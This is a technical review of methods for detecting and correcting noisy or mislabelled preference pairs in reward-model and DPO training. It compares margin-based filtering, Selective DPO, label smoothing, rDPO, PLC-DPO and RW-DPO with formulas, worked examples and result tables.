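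In the test-study pair, the chosen response is "That's a tough one." and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice. That label is very probably wrong. Wang and colleagues checked how typical this is using the validation set, which the models had not trained on. They sorted the pairs by average margin, split them into groups of 500, and asked GPT-4 to choose the better response in each pair. The original labels matched GPT-4's choices in 16.4% of the lowest group, 54.4% of the group nearest zero, and 95.6% of the highest group.

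These are held-out margins, so memorisation can't explain the pattern. However, the lowest group is only the bottom 3% of the roughly 17,000 validation pairs, so the 16.4% figure doesn't describe the whole quarter of pairs with negative average margins.

Wang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the sorted training data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation labels, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The remaining tenths all produced useful models, though the model trained on the highest tenth was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, probably because the pairs were so easy that it learned superficial patterns. When the team flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, those pairs became about as useful as ordinary data.

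Flipping the labels would help even if nobody had made a mistake, so the last result does not confirm that the labels were wrong, although they take it that way. Suppose every pair has a true reward gap of 1 and every label records a real preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of the labels still favour the response with the lower reward. A model trained only on those pairs would learn to prefer the worse response and would match 27% of new labels. Flipping the labels it was trained on would raise its accuracy to 73%.

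The GPT-4 comparison has the same weakness. GPT-4's label is a single best judgment of each pair, so it tends to differ from honest minority choices as well as from slips. At a true margin of −2 and a flip rate of 5%, the flip formula gives only a 28% chance that the label was flipped. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that the labels with the lowest margins usually favour the response most people would like less, but weaker evidence that someone recorded those labels incorrectly.

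### Flipping, softening and target margins

Wang and colleagues proposed three changes to training: flip the labels at the bottom of the list, soften those in the middle, and give every pair a target margin equal to its average margin, μ. But in their experiments on the full dataset, they softened the labels of pairs with negative average margins, not those near zero. Softening only the fourth tenth of the list, where margins are small, had almost no effect.

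Both versions of the paper print the target-margin loss as

loss = −[log σ(Δ) − μ]

Here μ is outside the logistic function. The ensemble has already fixed μ for each pair, so μ only adds a constant to the loss and has no effect on the gradient. With Δ = 1 and μ = 3, the loss rises from 0.31 to 3.31, but the gradient weight remains 0.27, as in ordinary training. In the *Llama 2* loss, which the team cites as its model, μ is inside the function and the weight rises to 0.88. The printed formula is probably a misprint, because the text describes the effect of the *Llama 2* form and the experiments show a difference from ordinary training.

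In that form, a target margin also protects against some wrong labels, because μ can be negative. For the test-study pair, a target of −5.86 reduces the gradient weight at Δ = 0 from 0.50 to 0.003. The protection weakens if the model later moves below the target, and the loss always pushes the margin up. This fits the results, where accuracy still fell late in training but less than with the plain loss.

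The later version adds a loss that combines all three changes. It replaces each label with the soft label σ(μ), which is 0.003 for the test-study pair, 0.50 for the running pair and 0.9999 for the address pair. This loss is lowest when the new model's margin equals μ, so the model learns to copy the ensemble's average. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on a pair after the ensemble was trained would change the sign of both μ and Δ and leave the loss the same. The human label therefore influences the new model only through the ensemble, and any mistake the ten models share becomes part of the training target.

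To test the reward models, Wang and colleagues used each one to train a chatbot or summariser with reinforcement learning. For each test, GPT-4-turbo compared the outputs on 100 prompts with those from a model trained on the plain loss. The table shows wins and losses but not ties.

| Change to the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
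| Flipped labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Target margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipped labels and target margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels from the ensemble | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

Flipping labels made a large difference to harmlessness and none to helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels for harmful prompts contained more noise. Another possibility is that for some of these pairs, some annotators preferred a refusal and others an answer. Flipping the minority labels would then make the reward model favour refusals more consistently, which would score as an improvement on a test that uses only aggressive prompts.

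Overfitting probably doesn't explain these gains, because the team ran reinforcement learning with reward models from the end of the first pass through the data, before most of the plain reward model's decline in accuracy. That model's accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, while the models with flipped or softened labels remained stable. With roughly 153,000 training pairs and 32 pairs per step, one pass takes about 4,800 steps, so the decline began around the time the model started seeing the same pairs again.

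### Selective DPO and the capacity explanation

A year later, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that many low-margin pairs have correct labels but are too difficult for the model. They first measured each pair's "learned step", the point in DPO training after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4. They tracked 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, with four models each trained on ten random subsets of the training data. The pairs reached their learned step in much the same order in every run, even though none of them were in the training data.

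Tracking every pair after every step is expensive, so their method, Selective DPO, uses the loss on held-out pairs instead. It works as follows:

1. Split the dataset randomly into two halves, and train one model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to calculate the loss on the half it did not train on.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, so that six models provide three held-out losses for every pair.
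4. Average the losses, keep the pairs with the lowest averages, and train the final model on them from easiest to hardest.

The average held-out loss correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93. Each loss is −log σ(Δ), which always falls as the margin Δ rises. The "hardest" pairs are therefore essentially those with the lowest held-out implicit margins, and Selective DPO sorts data in almost the same way as the ten-model ensemble.

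On UltraFeedback, the method kept the easiest half of the pairs. Gao and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO, label smoothing, and flipping the labels that the reward model ArmoRM contradicted. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with length-corrected rates in brackets.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 12.5 (15.1) | 15.5 (18.2) |
| DPO with flipped labels | 13.1 (15.4) | 15.9 (19.1) |
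| DPO with label smoothing | 12.7 (15.2) | 14.8 (17.7) |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 (27.1) | 25.3 (24.9) |

The advertised gains of 9–16% are percentage-point differences in raw win rate. Correcting for length shrinks the gains to 7 and 12 points, partly because Selective DPO produces longer answers. The scores for ordinary DPO came from another paper, but the team's own runs on four models also showed a clear benefit from leaving out the hard pairs. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as in order of difficulty, so most of the benefit came from the selection.

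Gao and colleagues tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled by flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, Argilla's dpo-mix-7k, and training the Mistral model on it. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. Neither mixing easy pairs with the hard ones nor changing the learning rate prevented the drop.

Gao and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of the same dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. The best share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. They conclude that larger models have the capacity to learn from harder pairs. The exact percentages are uncertain because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, with ArmoRM as the judge.

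Wrong labels could also produce this trend, because each model ranked the pairs by its own held-out losses. If 15% of the labels were wrong and a model ranked the pairs perfectly, all the wrong labels would come last and the best share would be 85%. A weaker model would mix correct labels in with the wrong ones, so it would have to stop earlier. The trend would then show that larger models are better at finding wrong labels, not that they can learn from harder pairs.

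The examples support both explanations at different points in the list. Around the 60% mark, where performance starts to fall, the labels look correct and the tasks require long arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs at the very end of the list are probably mislabelled. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is gushing and full of giggles and bounces. In one of the three hardest, a similarly gushing answer to a multiple-choice question is the *chosen* response and the rejected one is simply "Yes", as we would expect if the label were flipped.

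Dropping the hard pairs also lowered the Mistral model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.5% with Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers in the wrong format, but also note that many of the discarded pairs involved maths. Discarding those pairs should not have hurt the score if most of their labels had been wrong.

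### Why flipping helped in one study and failed in the other

The share of the data treated as mislabelled may explain much of the conflict. Flipping a group of labels reduces errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose 80% of the labels are wrong in the lowest tenth of a dataset, 20% in the next three tenths, and 5% in the rest, so that 17% are wrong overall. Flipping the lowest tenth would reduce this to 11%, but flipping the lowest four tenths would raise it to 29%. Gao and colleagues' test therefore rules out that most of the hardest 40% are mislabelled, but not that there is a smaller, heavily mislabelled tail, which is the part Wang and colleagues flipped in their main experiments.

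The datasets also differ in label quality. Anthropic's crowd workers often disagreed with its researchers, whereas Argilla's dataset has a reputation for high quality. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, which may judge badly but doesn't make accidental slips. Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback than on Argilla's data, and they note that UltraFeedback is known to contain mislabelled pairs. Flipping might have worked better on UltraFeedback, but flipping the labels that ArmoRM contradicted brought only a small gain, which suggests otherwise.

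A negative margin is also stronger evidence of a wrong label if the model has already trained on the pair. If a held-out margin is negative, the label may be wrong, or the pair may require a skill that the rest of the data didn't teach, such as translating into Filipino. Training on the pair can teach that skill and make the margin positive. But a positive margin after training doesn't show that the label is right, because the model may have memorised a wrong one. Wang and colleagues' sorted training list is therefore better at excluding unfamiliar but correct pairs, while Selective DPO's list is better at catching flipped labels that a model would otherwise memorise.

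Deng and colleagues found that a model quickly fit strongly contradicted labels and had trouble fitting only pairs with margins near zero. This helps separate wrong labels from limited model capacity as explanations for negative margins. If the most negative pairs were beyond the model's capacity, it should have had trouble fitting them. Limited capacity is a better explanation for the pairs near zero, although these would also be hard to fit if they were close calls.

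Using GPT-4 to check the labels probably makes the case for flipping them look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by noting that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time. People usually agree much less often on preference data, so these comparisons were probably easier than those in the middle of the sorted list. GPT-4 and the reward models may also share biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which would lead GPT-4 to reject some of the same correct labels. A GPT-4 model also judged the final chatbots, so a chatbot could score higher by matching GPT-4's preferences.

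### Comparing labels with scores in open datasets

A trainer can check a dataset with a public reward model instead of training an ensemble. *When Data is the Algorithm* did this for five open datasets using FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The code dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer pairs where the scores contradicted the label, possibly because syntax errors and missing features are easier to spot.

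Negative margins don't show that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because reward models often disagree with human labels at a similar rate or higher. Meta's helpfulness model, for example, contradicted nearly a fifth of even the strongest held-out labels. HelpSteer's margins also cluster around zero, so many of its contradictions are probably close calls. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to FsfairX, but the two models may share errors because reward models often train on overlapping data.

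The researchers used the scores to build a new dataset, UltraMix. They kept pairs with well-written prompts in which the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one and also had a fairly high score of its own. With the resulting 170,000 pairs, a Llama model averaged 54.16 over 14 benchmarks, only slightly above its 53.96 with TuluDPO. The filter had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning tasks. Adding back 20,000 pairs, mostly maths and code, improved the mix and raised the average to 56.04. A Qwen model averaged 59.56 with TuluDPO, 60.48 with the filtered pairs and 62.05 after the addition. In separate tests, the researchers found that filtering by reward alone was insufficient.

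A margin also conceals whether the two responses are both good or both bad. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, therefore plot each prompt by the average score of its responses and by the variance of those scores. To get the scores, they measured how similar each response was to an answer written by GPT-4o. They then trained a Llama-3-8B model with DPO on different thirds of UltraFeedback:

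| Training data | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| High variance | 8.6 |
| Low variance, low average | 11.6 |
| Random third | 13.5 |
| Low variance, high average | 17.7 |
| Full dataset | 18.2 |

This may still be compatible with the good results Deng and colleagues got from large margins. Variance ignores the label, so the high-variance third can include pairs with large negative margins as well as large positive ones. The difference between the two low-variance groups is more informative, because a filter based on margins alone would treat them alike.

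Lee and colleagues also use the scores to look for wrong labels. For each prompt, they calculate the cosine similarity between UltraFeedback's ratings and their own scores, and treat a low value as a warning sign. But cosine similarity is a poor test of whether two sets of positive numbers have the same order. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the order is reversed, yet the similarity is 0.99.

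Their own example shows the opposite problem. The question asks for a singer's name. The only response that gives just the correct name scores 1.0, while the other three score between 0.08 and 0.22. UltraFeedback rated that response third out of four, so the ratings do look wrong. But putting them in the right order would raise the similarity only from 0.67 to 0.74, so the low value comes mainly from the uneven scores rather than the rating mistake.

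To check the method, they trained models on the 1% of data with the lowest similarity, using either the original labels or labels derived from their scores. They report that the derived labels worked consistently better, but these were ahead on only six of eight measures, usually by small amounts. On the 1% with the highest similarity, where the original labels should be reliable, the derived labels were still ahead on four measures, behind on three and tied on one. The test therefore provides little evidence that low similarity identifies wrong labels.

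### Filtering by how a margin moves in training

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, look at how a pair's margin changes during training. They train a copy of a base model on the whole dataset and measure each pair's margin with both models. The base model's implicit margin would always be zero, so they use the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses. Their filter drops a pair if this difference was negative before training and more negative afterwards. The figures below are invented.

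| Gap before training | Gap after training | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −35 | −15 | Drop |
| −20 | −5 | +15 | Keep |
| +10 | −5 | −15 | Keep |

The change in the gap is the ordinary implicit margin divided by β. The filter therefore drops a pair only when the base model already favoured the rejected response and the implicit margin is negative even after the model has trained on that pair. The condition on the base model makes the filter more cautious.

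A second step is supposed to remove many of the remaining pairs whose gap is still close to zero after training. The paper gives the probability of keeping a pair as

P(keep) = ½ [1 − tanh((x − τ)/γ)]

where x is the absolute gap after training, τ is a threshold and γ controls how sharp the cutoff is. With τ = 14 and γ = 1, the formula keeps almost every pair with a gap near 0 and discards almost every pair with a gap above 20, which is the reverse of what the text describes. Replacing the minus sign before tanh with a plus would fix it. The experiments probably used the corrected form, since the researchers report that this threshold removed only 6% of the data, and gaps in their dataset often run into the hundreds.

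Ru and colleagues tested the filter on four small models using 8,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. With random batches, it raised the length-corrected win rate by an average of 2.8 points. When they also arranged the batches to contain a wide range of margins, the filter added only 0.9 points. On the smallest Llama model, removing about 10% of the pairs worked best, and removing more made performance worse. They didn't test dropping contradicted labels and dropping close calls separately, so the gain could have come from either or both.

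The condition on the base model can also make the filter miss wrong labels. Short responses usually have much higher total log-probabilities than long ones. In the test-study pair, the base model would almost certainly give "That's a tough one." a higher log-probability than a full paragraph of advice. The gap would start out positive, so the filter would keep the pair no matter how far training reduced the gap.

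## Down-weighting or reversing suspect labels during training

The ten-model ensemble and Selective DPO both score every pair before the final training run. A trainer can instead use the current implicit margin to adjust a pair's influence during training. This needs no extra models and lets the trainer partly discount a label. But the margins come from the model that is learning from the suspect labels, so an early mistake can reinforce itself.

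### One flip rate for every pair

The first corrections assumed that every label has the same chance ε of being flipped. In 2023, Eric Mitchell adapted label smoothing to DPO as "conservative DPO" (cDPO), which trains on the recorded label with weight 1 − ε and on its opposite with weight ε. This is the soft-label loss with p = 1 − ε for every pair. Its gradient weight is σ(−Δ) − ε, so every pair's weight is reduced by the same amount.

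*Provably Robust DPO* shows that smoothing biases the loss, and proposes a method called rDPO that subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The table gives the gradient weights at a flip rate of 20%.

| Margin Δ | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
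| +3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |

Suppose the model correctly favours one response by a margin of 3 in each of five similar pairs, and one label is flipped. Under rDPO, the four correct labels push the margin up with a total weight of 1.52, and the flipped one pushes it down with a weight of 1.29. The difference, about 0.24, equals the total weight of five correct labels under plain DPO.

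The flipped label gets more weight than it would in plain DPO, and the method relies on the correct labels to outweigh it. In both methods, the labels that the model contradicts most still have the largest weights. The formulas include an estimate of how many labels are wrong, but a contradiction does not count as evidence that a particular label is wrong.

The cancellation in rDPO also multiplies the guaranteed bound on the error by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at a flip rate ε of 20% and 5 at 40%. The trainer must know ε or tune it. If the model can memorise individual pairs, the rDPO loss falls without limit as their margins grow, whether or not their labels are right.

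### What reversing a label does to the gradient

A training method can treat a margin that contradicts the label as evidence that the label was flipped. At a flip rate of 20%, the flip formula gives a label with a true margin of −3 an 83% chance of being flipped. A trainer could put 83% of the pair's weight on the opposite label and 17% on the recorded one, then update the model and repeat. Statisticians call this expectation–maximisation. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes *RE-PO* (2026) as using a method of this type.

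In this example, the recorded label pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.16, and the opposite label pushes it down with a weight of 0.04. The net weight is +0.12, compared with 0.95 in plain DPO. The update still moves slightly towards the recorded label, even with 83% of the loss weight on the opposite one, because the model already ranks the pair the opposite way and that label's gradient is small.

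Completely reversing a label at a margin of −3 gives the pair a weight of only −0.05, which is almost the same as dropping it. At a margin of −0.2, the weight is −0.45. Reversal therefore differs most from dropping when the margin is close to zero, which is also where the evidence for a flip is weakest.

Two other methods reduce a suspect label's influence without reversing it. ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, combines smaller gradient weights for uncertain pairs with repeated filtering. R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues published in 2024 for reward models and also extended to DPO, adds an offset s to each pair's margin and charges a penalty proportional to its size:

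loss = −log σ(Δ + s) + λs

The best offset s is zero when the pair's ordinary gradient weight is below λ. Otherwise, s grows until the weight falls to λ, so R3M effectively caps every pair's weight at λ. With λ at 0.6, the weight of pair C from the running example drops from 0.95 to 0.6, while the weights of pairs A and B don't change. Luo and colleagues point out that R3M's theory requires the share of corrupted labels to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, which there is no reason to expect of real annotation errors.

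### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO, from August 2026, divides each pair's weight among three states. "Clean" means that the model should learn the recorded label, "flip" that it should learn the opposite, and "tie" that it should learn no strong preference. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the implicit margin Δ of each pair and block gradients through this copy, so that the model can't lower its loss by changing a pair's state.
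2. Standardise the margin: z = (Δ − μ)/s, where μ and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent margins.
3. Give the states weights proportional to e^(z/0.55) for clean, e^(−z/0.55) for flip and e^(−|z|/1.15) for tie, each multiplied by a fixed starting preference for that state. The constants 0.55 and 1.15 are the default settings.
4. Use these weights to mix three losses: −log σ(Δ) for clean, −log σ(−Δ) for flip and log(1 + e^|Δ|) for tie.
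5. Blend the result with the ordinary DPO loss. The mixed loss counts for more when one state clearly dominates, up to a maximum of 85%.

The method uses only the ordinary loss for the first 7% of training. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei et al., 2026) explains why such a delay makes sense. If flips are uniformly random, its theory guarantees a benefit from down-weighting only once the flip rate exceeds the average probability that the model gives to the wrong response. That probability is 50% at the start, when every implicit margin is zero, so reducing a pair's weight then removes more correct signal than noise.

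Suppose a pair has a margin of −0.2, while recent margins average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so z is −1. If the starting preferences are equal, the weights are 91% flip, 6% tie and 2% clean, and the mixed loss makes up 76% of the total. The pair's gradient weight changes from +0.55 in plain DPO to −0.15, so the model learns the opposite of the label.

That is a strong response to weak evidence, since at a flip rate of 20%, a true margin of −0.2 would mean only a 23% chance that the label was flipped. Early margins may well understate what the model has learned, which is a reason to standardise them. But a standardised margin measures how unusual a pair is within its dataset, and in a clean dataset even the most unusual pairs are correctly labelled.

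Subtracting the mean can also reverse the training signal for pairs whose margins support their labels. If margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a pair with a margin of +0.5 also has a z of −1. PLC-DPO would give this pair a gradient weight of −0.37, even though its positive margin supports the label. Margins tend to rise during training, so more pairs can fall below average while their margins stay positive. A starting preference for "clean" reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one test with 5% planted flips, "flip" was the leading state for 26% of pairs.

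The tie loss is identical to the flip loss when the margin is positive and to the clean loss when it is negative. It pushes the margin towards zero with a weight of at least 0.5 and changes direction when the margin crosses zero.

### How well PLC-DPO trains a model

Cho and colleagues report win rates against plain DPO, usually with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The runner-up averaged 55.5%. They call it "rDPO" but cite a paper on controlling answer length for it, so it may be a different method with a similar name.

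The scores behind the average vary widely by dataset. PLC-DPO scored 60.7% on UltraFeedback and 74.3% on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen responses are better, but only about 50% on Nectar and ORPO-mix. ROPO scored 59.6% on UltraFeedback but 34.6% on Nectar.

For the noise tests, the researchers swapped the responses in a random share of pairs. The table shows win rates on the Vicuna benchmark for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, measured against DPO trained on the original labels.

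| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RE-PO* | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| γ-PO | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

PLC-DPO leads at every flip rate, but the benchmark has only 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of up to 5.6 points, and the rise at 20% is probably due to chance. In a second test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on Nectar and ORPO-mix with 30% of the labels flipped. PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the same data 72.3% and 69.5% of the time, and ROPO did so 69.3% and 68.7% of the time. On Nectar without deliberately flipped labels, ROPO had won only 25.9% of the time on the same benchmarks. Dropping and down-weighting pairs seems to help about as much as reversing them when many labels are wrong, but to hurt performance far more when few are.

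The ablations measure what each part of PLC-DPO contributes for the smaller model, without planted flips:

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0 |
| Without the tie state | 57.6 |
| Without running calibration of the margins | 57.5 |
| Down-weighting uncertain pairs only | 53.4 |
| Without the flip state | 51.6 |
| Rescaling margins only | 51.2 |
| Without the warm-up and confidence blending | 48.9 |

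The flip state matters far more than the tie state. These results come from single runs on four benchmarks, which Cho and colleagues chose because the full method shows the clearest trend on them. The four exclude MT-Bench and Anthropic's dialogues, where the same model lost to plain DPO with win rates of 42.5% and 45.8%.

Removing both the warm-up and the confidence blending hurt results the most, but the warm-up may not be the main reason. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, removing only the warm-up gave a win rate of 57.9%, against 58.3% for the default. All 24 settings in that series beat DPO, with win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%.

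### Do the weights pick out ties and flips?

To test the tie state, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal ratings. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. With 30% of pairs replaced, PLC-DPO's win rate was 68.5%, compared with 51.6% for RE-PO, which has no tie state.

However, the tie state probably didn't produce most of that gain. When a model trained on the original data scored the 30% dataset, planted ties had an average tie weight of 0.094, compared with 0.084 for other pairs. Their average flip weight rose much more, from 0.127 to 0.194. The method therefore treats many equal pairs as possible flips. This can still prevent a strong update, because the flip and clean losses partly cancel.

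Human disagreement had a similarly small effect on the tie weight. On 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, which has several annotators per pair, the mean tie weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when a tie was the most common answer. The means rise in the expected order, and with so many pairs the differences are very unlikely to be chance. But even when a tie was the most common answer, the other two states held 90% of the weight on average.

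For flips, the paper reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher score than a randomly chosen unflipped pair, with ties counting as half. A score unrelated to flips gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every flipped pair above every unflipped pair gives 1.

With 20% of labels deliberately flipped, PLC-DPO's flip weight had an AUROC of 0.731 for detecting the flips, averaging 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. This separation is useful for adjusting weights but poor for identifying individual errors. If the flip weights in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, flagging the top fifth of pairs would catch about 42% of the flips, and about 58% of the flags would be wrong.

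Cho and colleagues also checked whether early mistakes reinforced themselves. Only 1.9% of the total correction took place in the first fifth of training. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.734, which suggests that the early corrections didn't make the model keep its first guesses. This result doesn't rule out mistakes that plain DPO would also learn during a longer warm-up.

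On 8,000 held-out, unaltered UltraFeedback pairs, PLC-DPO's flip weight also predicted where an independent reward model disagreed with the labels (AUROC 0.779). The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of them. This shows that the weights reflect more than the quirks of a single model, but two models can make the same mistake or favor the same style.

A third test, on "hard pairs", gave much worse results. The AUROC was 0.293 with 5% of labels flipped and reached only 0.592 with 30%. At the 5% level, planted flips had an average flip weight of 0.074, compared with 0.275 for other pairs, so the method treated the false labels as more reliable than the rest. This may be because the model tends to rank hard pairs wrongly, so that flipping a correct label makes it match the model's ranking. Cho and colleagues warn that the other pairs can contain natural errors too, but those would have to be extremely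 common to produce an AUROC this far below 0.5.

### RW-DPO: one reliability weight per pair

RW-DPO, from October 2026, turns Luo and colleagues' label reliability w into a weight between 0 and 1 that it estimates for each pair during training. The loss is

−log[wσ(Δ) + (1 − w)σ(−Δ)]

At w = 1 this is the DPO loss. At w = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 the model learns the opposite label. If the weights could vary freely, the loss would set w to 0 for every pair with a negative margin and accept whatever the model already predicted. RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for distrust. With u = −log w, the penalty is

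λu − u²/(2a) while u is below aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

A fully trusted pair has a u of 0 and incurs no penalty. The penalty rises steeply at first, so mild contradictions leave w at exactly 1. It then flattens, so a trainer can choose settings at which a strong contradiction reduces w to 0.

The weight updates use z, the margin divided by the margins' spread. Unlike PLC-DPO, the method doesn't subtract the average, so a negative z always means that the model contradicts the label. A pair with a positive z gets a weight of 1. For a negative z, the new weight is

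w_new = k(1 + t) / [2t(1 + k)], with a maximum of 1

where t = tanh(|z|/2) measures the strength of the contradiction and k = λ + log(w)/a is the slope of the penalty at the old weight. If k would be zero or less, w becomes 0. The trainer alternates this update with ordinary gradient steps on the model.

In their language-model experiments, Luo and colleagues used settings equivalent to λ = 1.34 and a = 3.96, which leave a pair's weight unchanged unless z is below −0.85. Suppose a pair has a margin of −0.6 and the spread is 0.3, so that z = −2 and t = 0.76. Its weight w starts at 1, drops to 0.66 after one update, and settles at 0.64 after the second. The pair's gradient weight falls further, from 0.65 to 0.14, because it reaches zero when w is 0.5.

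At these settings, w can't fall below about 0.54 however strongly the model contradicts the label, so RW-DPO never reverses a label in the language-model experiments. With other settings that Luo and colleagues recommend for recovering flipped labels, the same pair's weight would fall from 1 to 0.73, 0.65 and 0.61, and eventually to 0.

### Detection in simulations and in language models

In one set of simulations, Luo and colleagues planted flips only on clear-cut pairs, where the true reward gap was at least 3.5:

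| Method | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Capped weights, as in R3M | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| Dropping the worst-fitting pairs | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |

RW-DPO is far more selective than PLC-DPO, but dropping the worst-fitting pairs works as well here. When the labels are clean, dropping pairs does much worse, with an estimation error of 0.722 compared with 0.178 for RW-DPO. In both kinds of test, the researchers tuned every method on a validation set with known clean labels, which a trainer who doubts the labels may not have.

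When they instead flipped labels at random, RW-DPO reduced the average error in the estimated rewards from 0.632 to 0.381. Almost all of this reduction came from correcting the rewards' scale. The error in their direction, which determines how the model ranks responses, was 0.378 for RW-DPO and 0.383 for plain DPO. Uniformly random flips mostly don't change the rankings, so even a good correction can't improve them much.

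For the language-model test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. RW-DPO found only 30–31% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11–13% of the unflipped labels. The precision of its flags rose from 0.24 to 0.40 to 0.50 as the flip rate grew. Random flagging would have a precision of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, so the method's advantage over chance narrowed from 2.4 times to 1.7 times.

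The simulation and the language-model test differ in more than the source of the margins. Random flips also fall on close calls, where margins can't reveal them. Some of the false flags may be real errors, since UltraFeedback already contains mislabelled pairs. Under the same bell-curve assumption, RW-DPO's rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70, slightly below the 0.731 reported for PLC-DPO. A stricter threshold would raise precision but miss more flips.

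### Why better training doesn't prove correct detection

Despite this weak detection, both methods trained models that beat DPO trained on clean labels. The next table shows the win rates Luo and colleagues reported against clean-label DPO after two passes through the data. The last column shows how often each model ranked clean held-out pairs correctly after training with 30% of the labels flipped.

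| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Ranking accuracy at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 65.3 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 66.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 64.6* |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 61.2 |

*Average over the three flip rates; the figure at 30% was 64.3.

If RW-DPO worked mainly by undoing planted flips, it could at best match DPO on clean labels. At a flip rate of 30%, it missed 70% of the flips and still scored 55.1. Luo and colleagues also measured how much weight PLC-DPO's loss put on the opposite label for each pair. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of the total correction, exactly what random corrections would give. For RW-DPO, the shares were 26%, 43% and 51%, yet the two methods' win rates are almost the same.

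This seems to contradict the AUROC of 0.731 from PLC-DPO's own paper, but Cho and colleagues accumulated the weights during training, whereas Luo and colleagues recalculated them from the finished model. By then, the model may have learned the planted flips, so their margins would no longer stand out. For RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues used the weights from the second pass of training, which somewhat favours their own method. PLC-DPO may have targeted flips better earlier in training, but its final weights can't be used to identify the wrong labels.

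Part of the gain could come from the judge. Skywork-Reward-V2 decided the win rates in both papers, and it is also the "independent" reward model that PLC-DPO's flip weights were tested against on clean data, where they predicted which labels it would disagree with. Reversing those labels would move a model towards the judge's preferences whether or not the labels were wrong. Cho and colleagues repeated some comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The 7-billion-parameter PLC-DPO model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 61.4% with Skywork and 56.8% with Claude, and on Vicuna it was 76.9% with Skywork and 61.3% with Claude. The Claude comparison used only 200 of the AlpacaEval prompts, but PLC-DPO probably keeps some of its advantage under a different judge.

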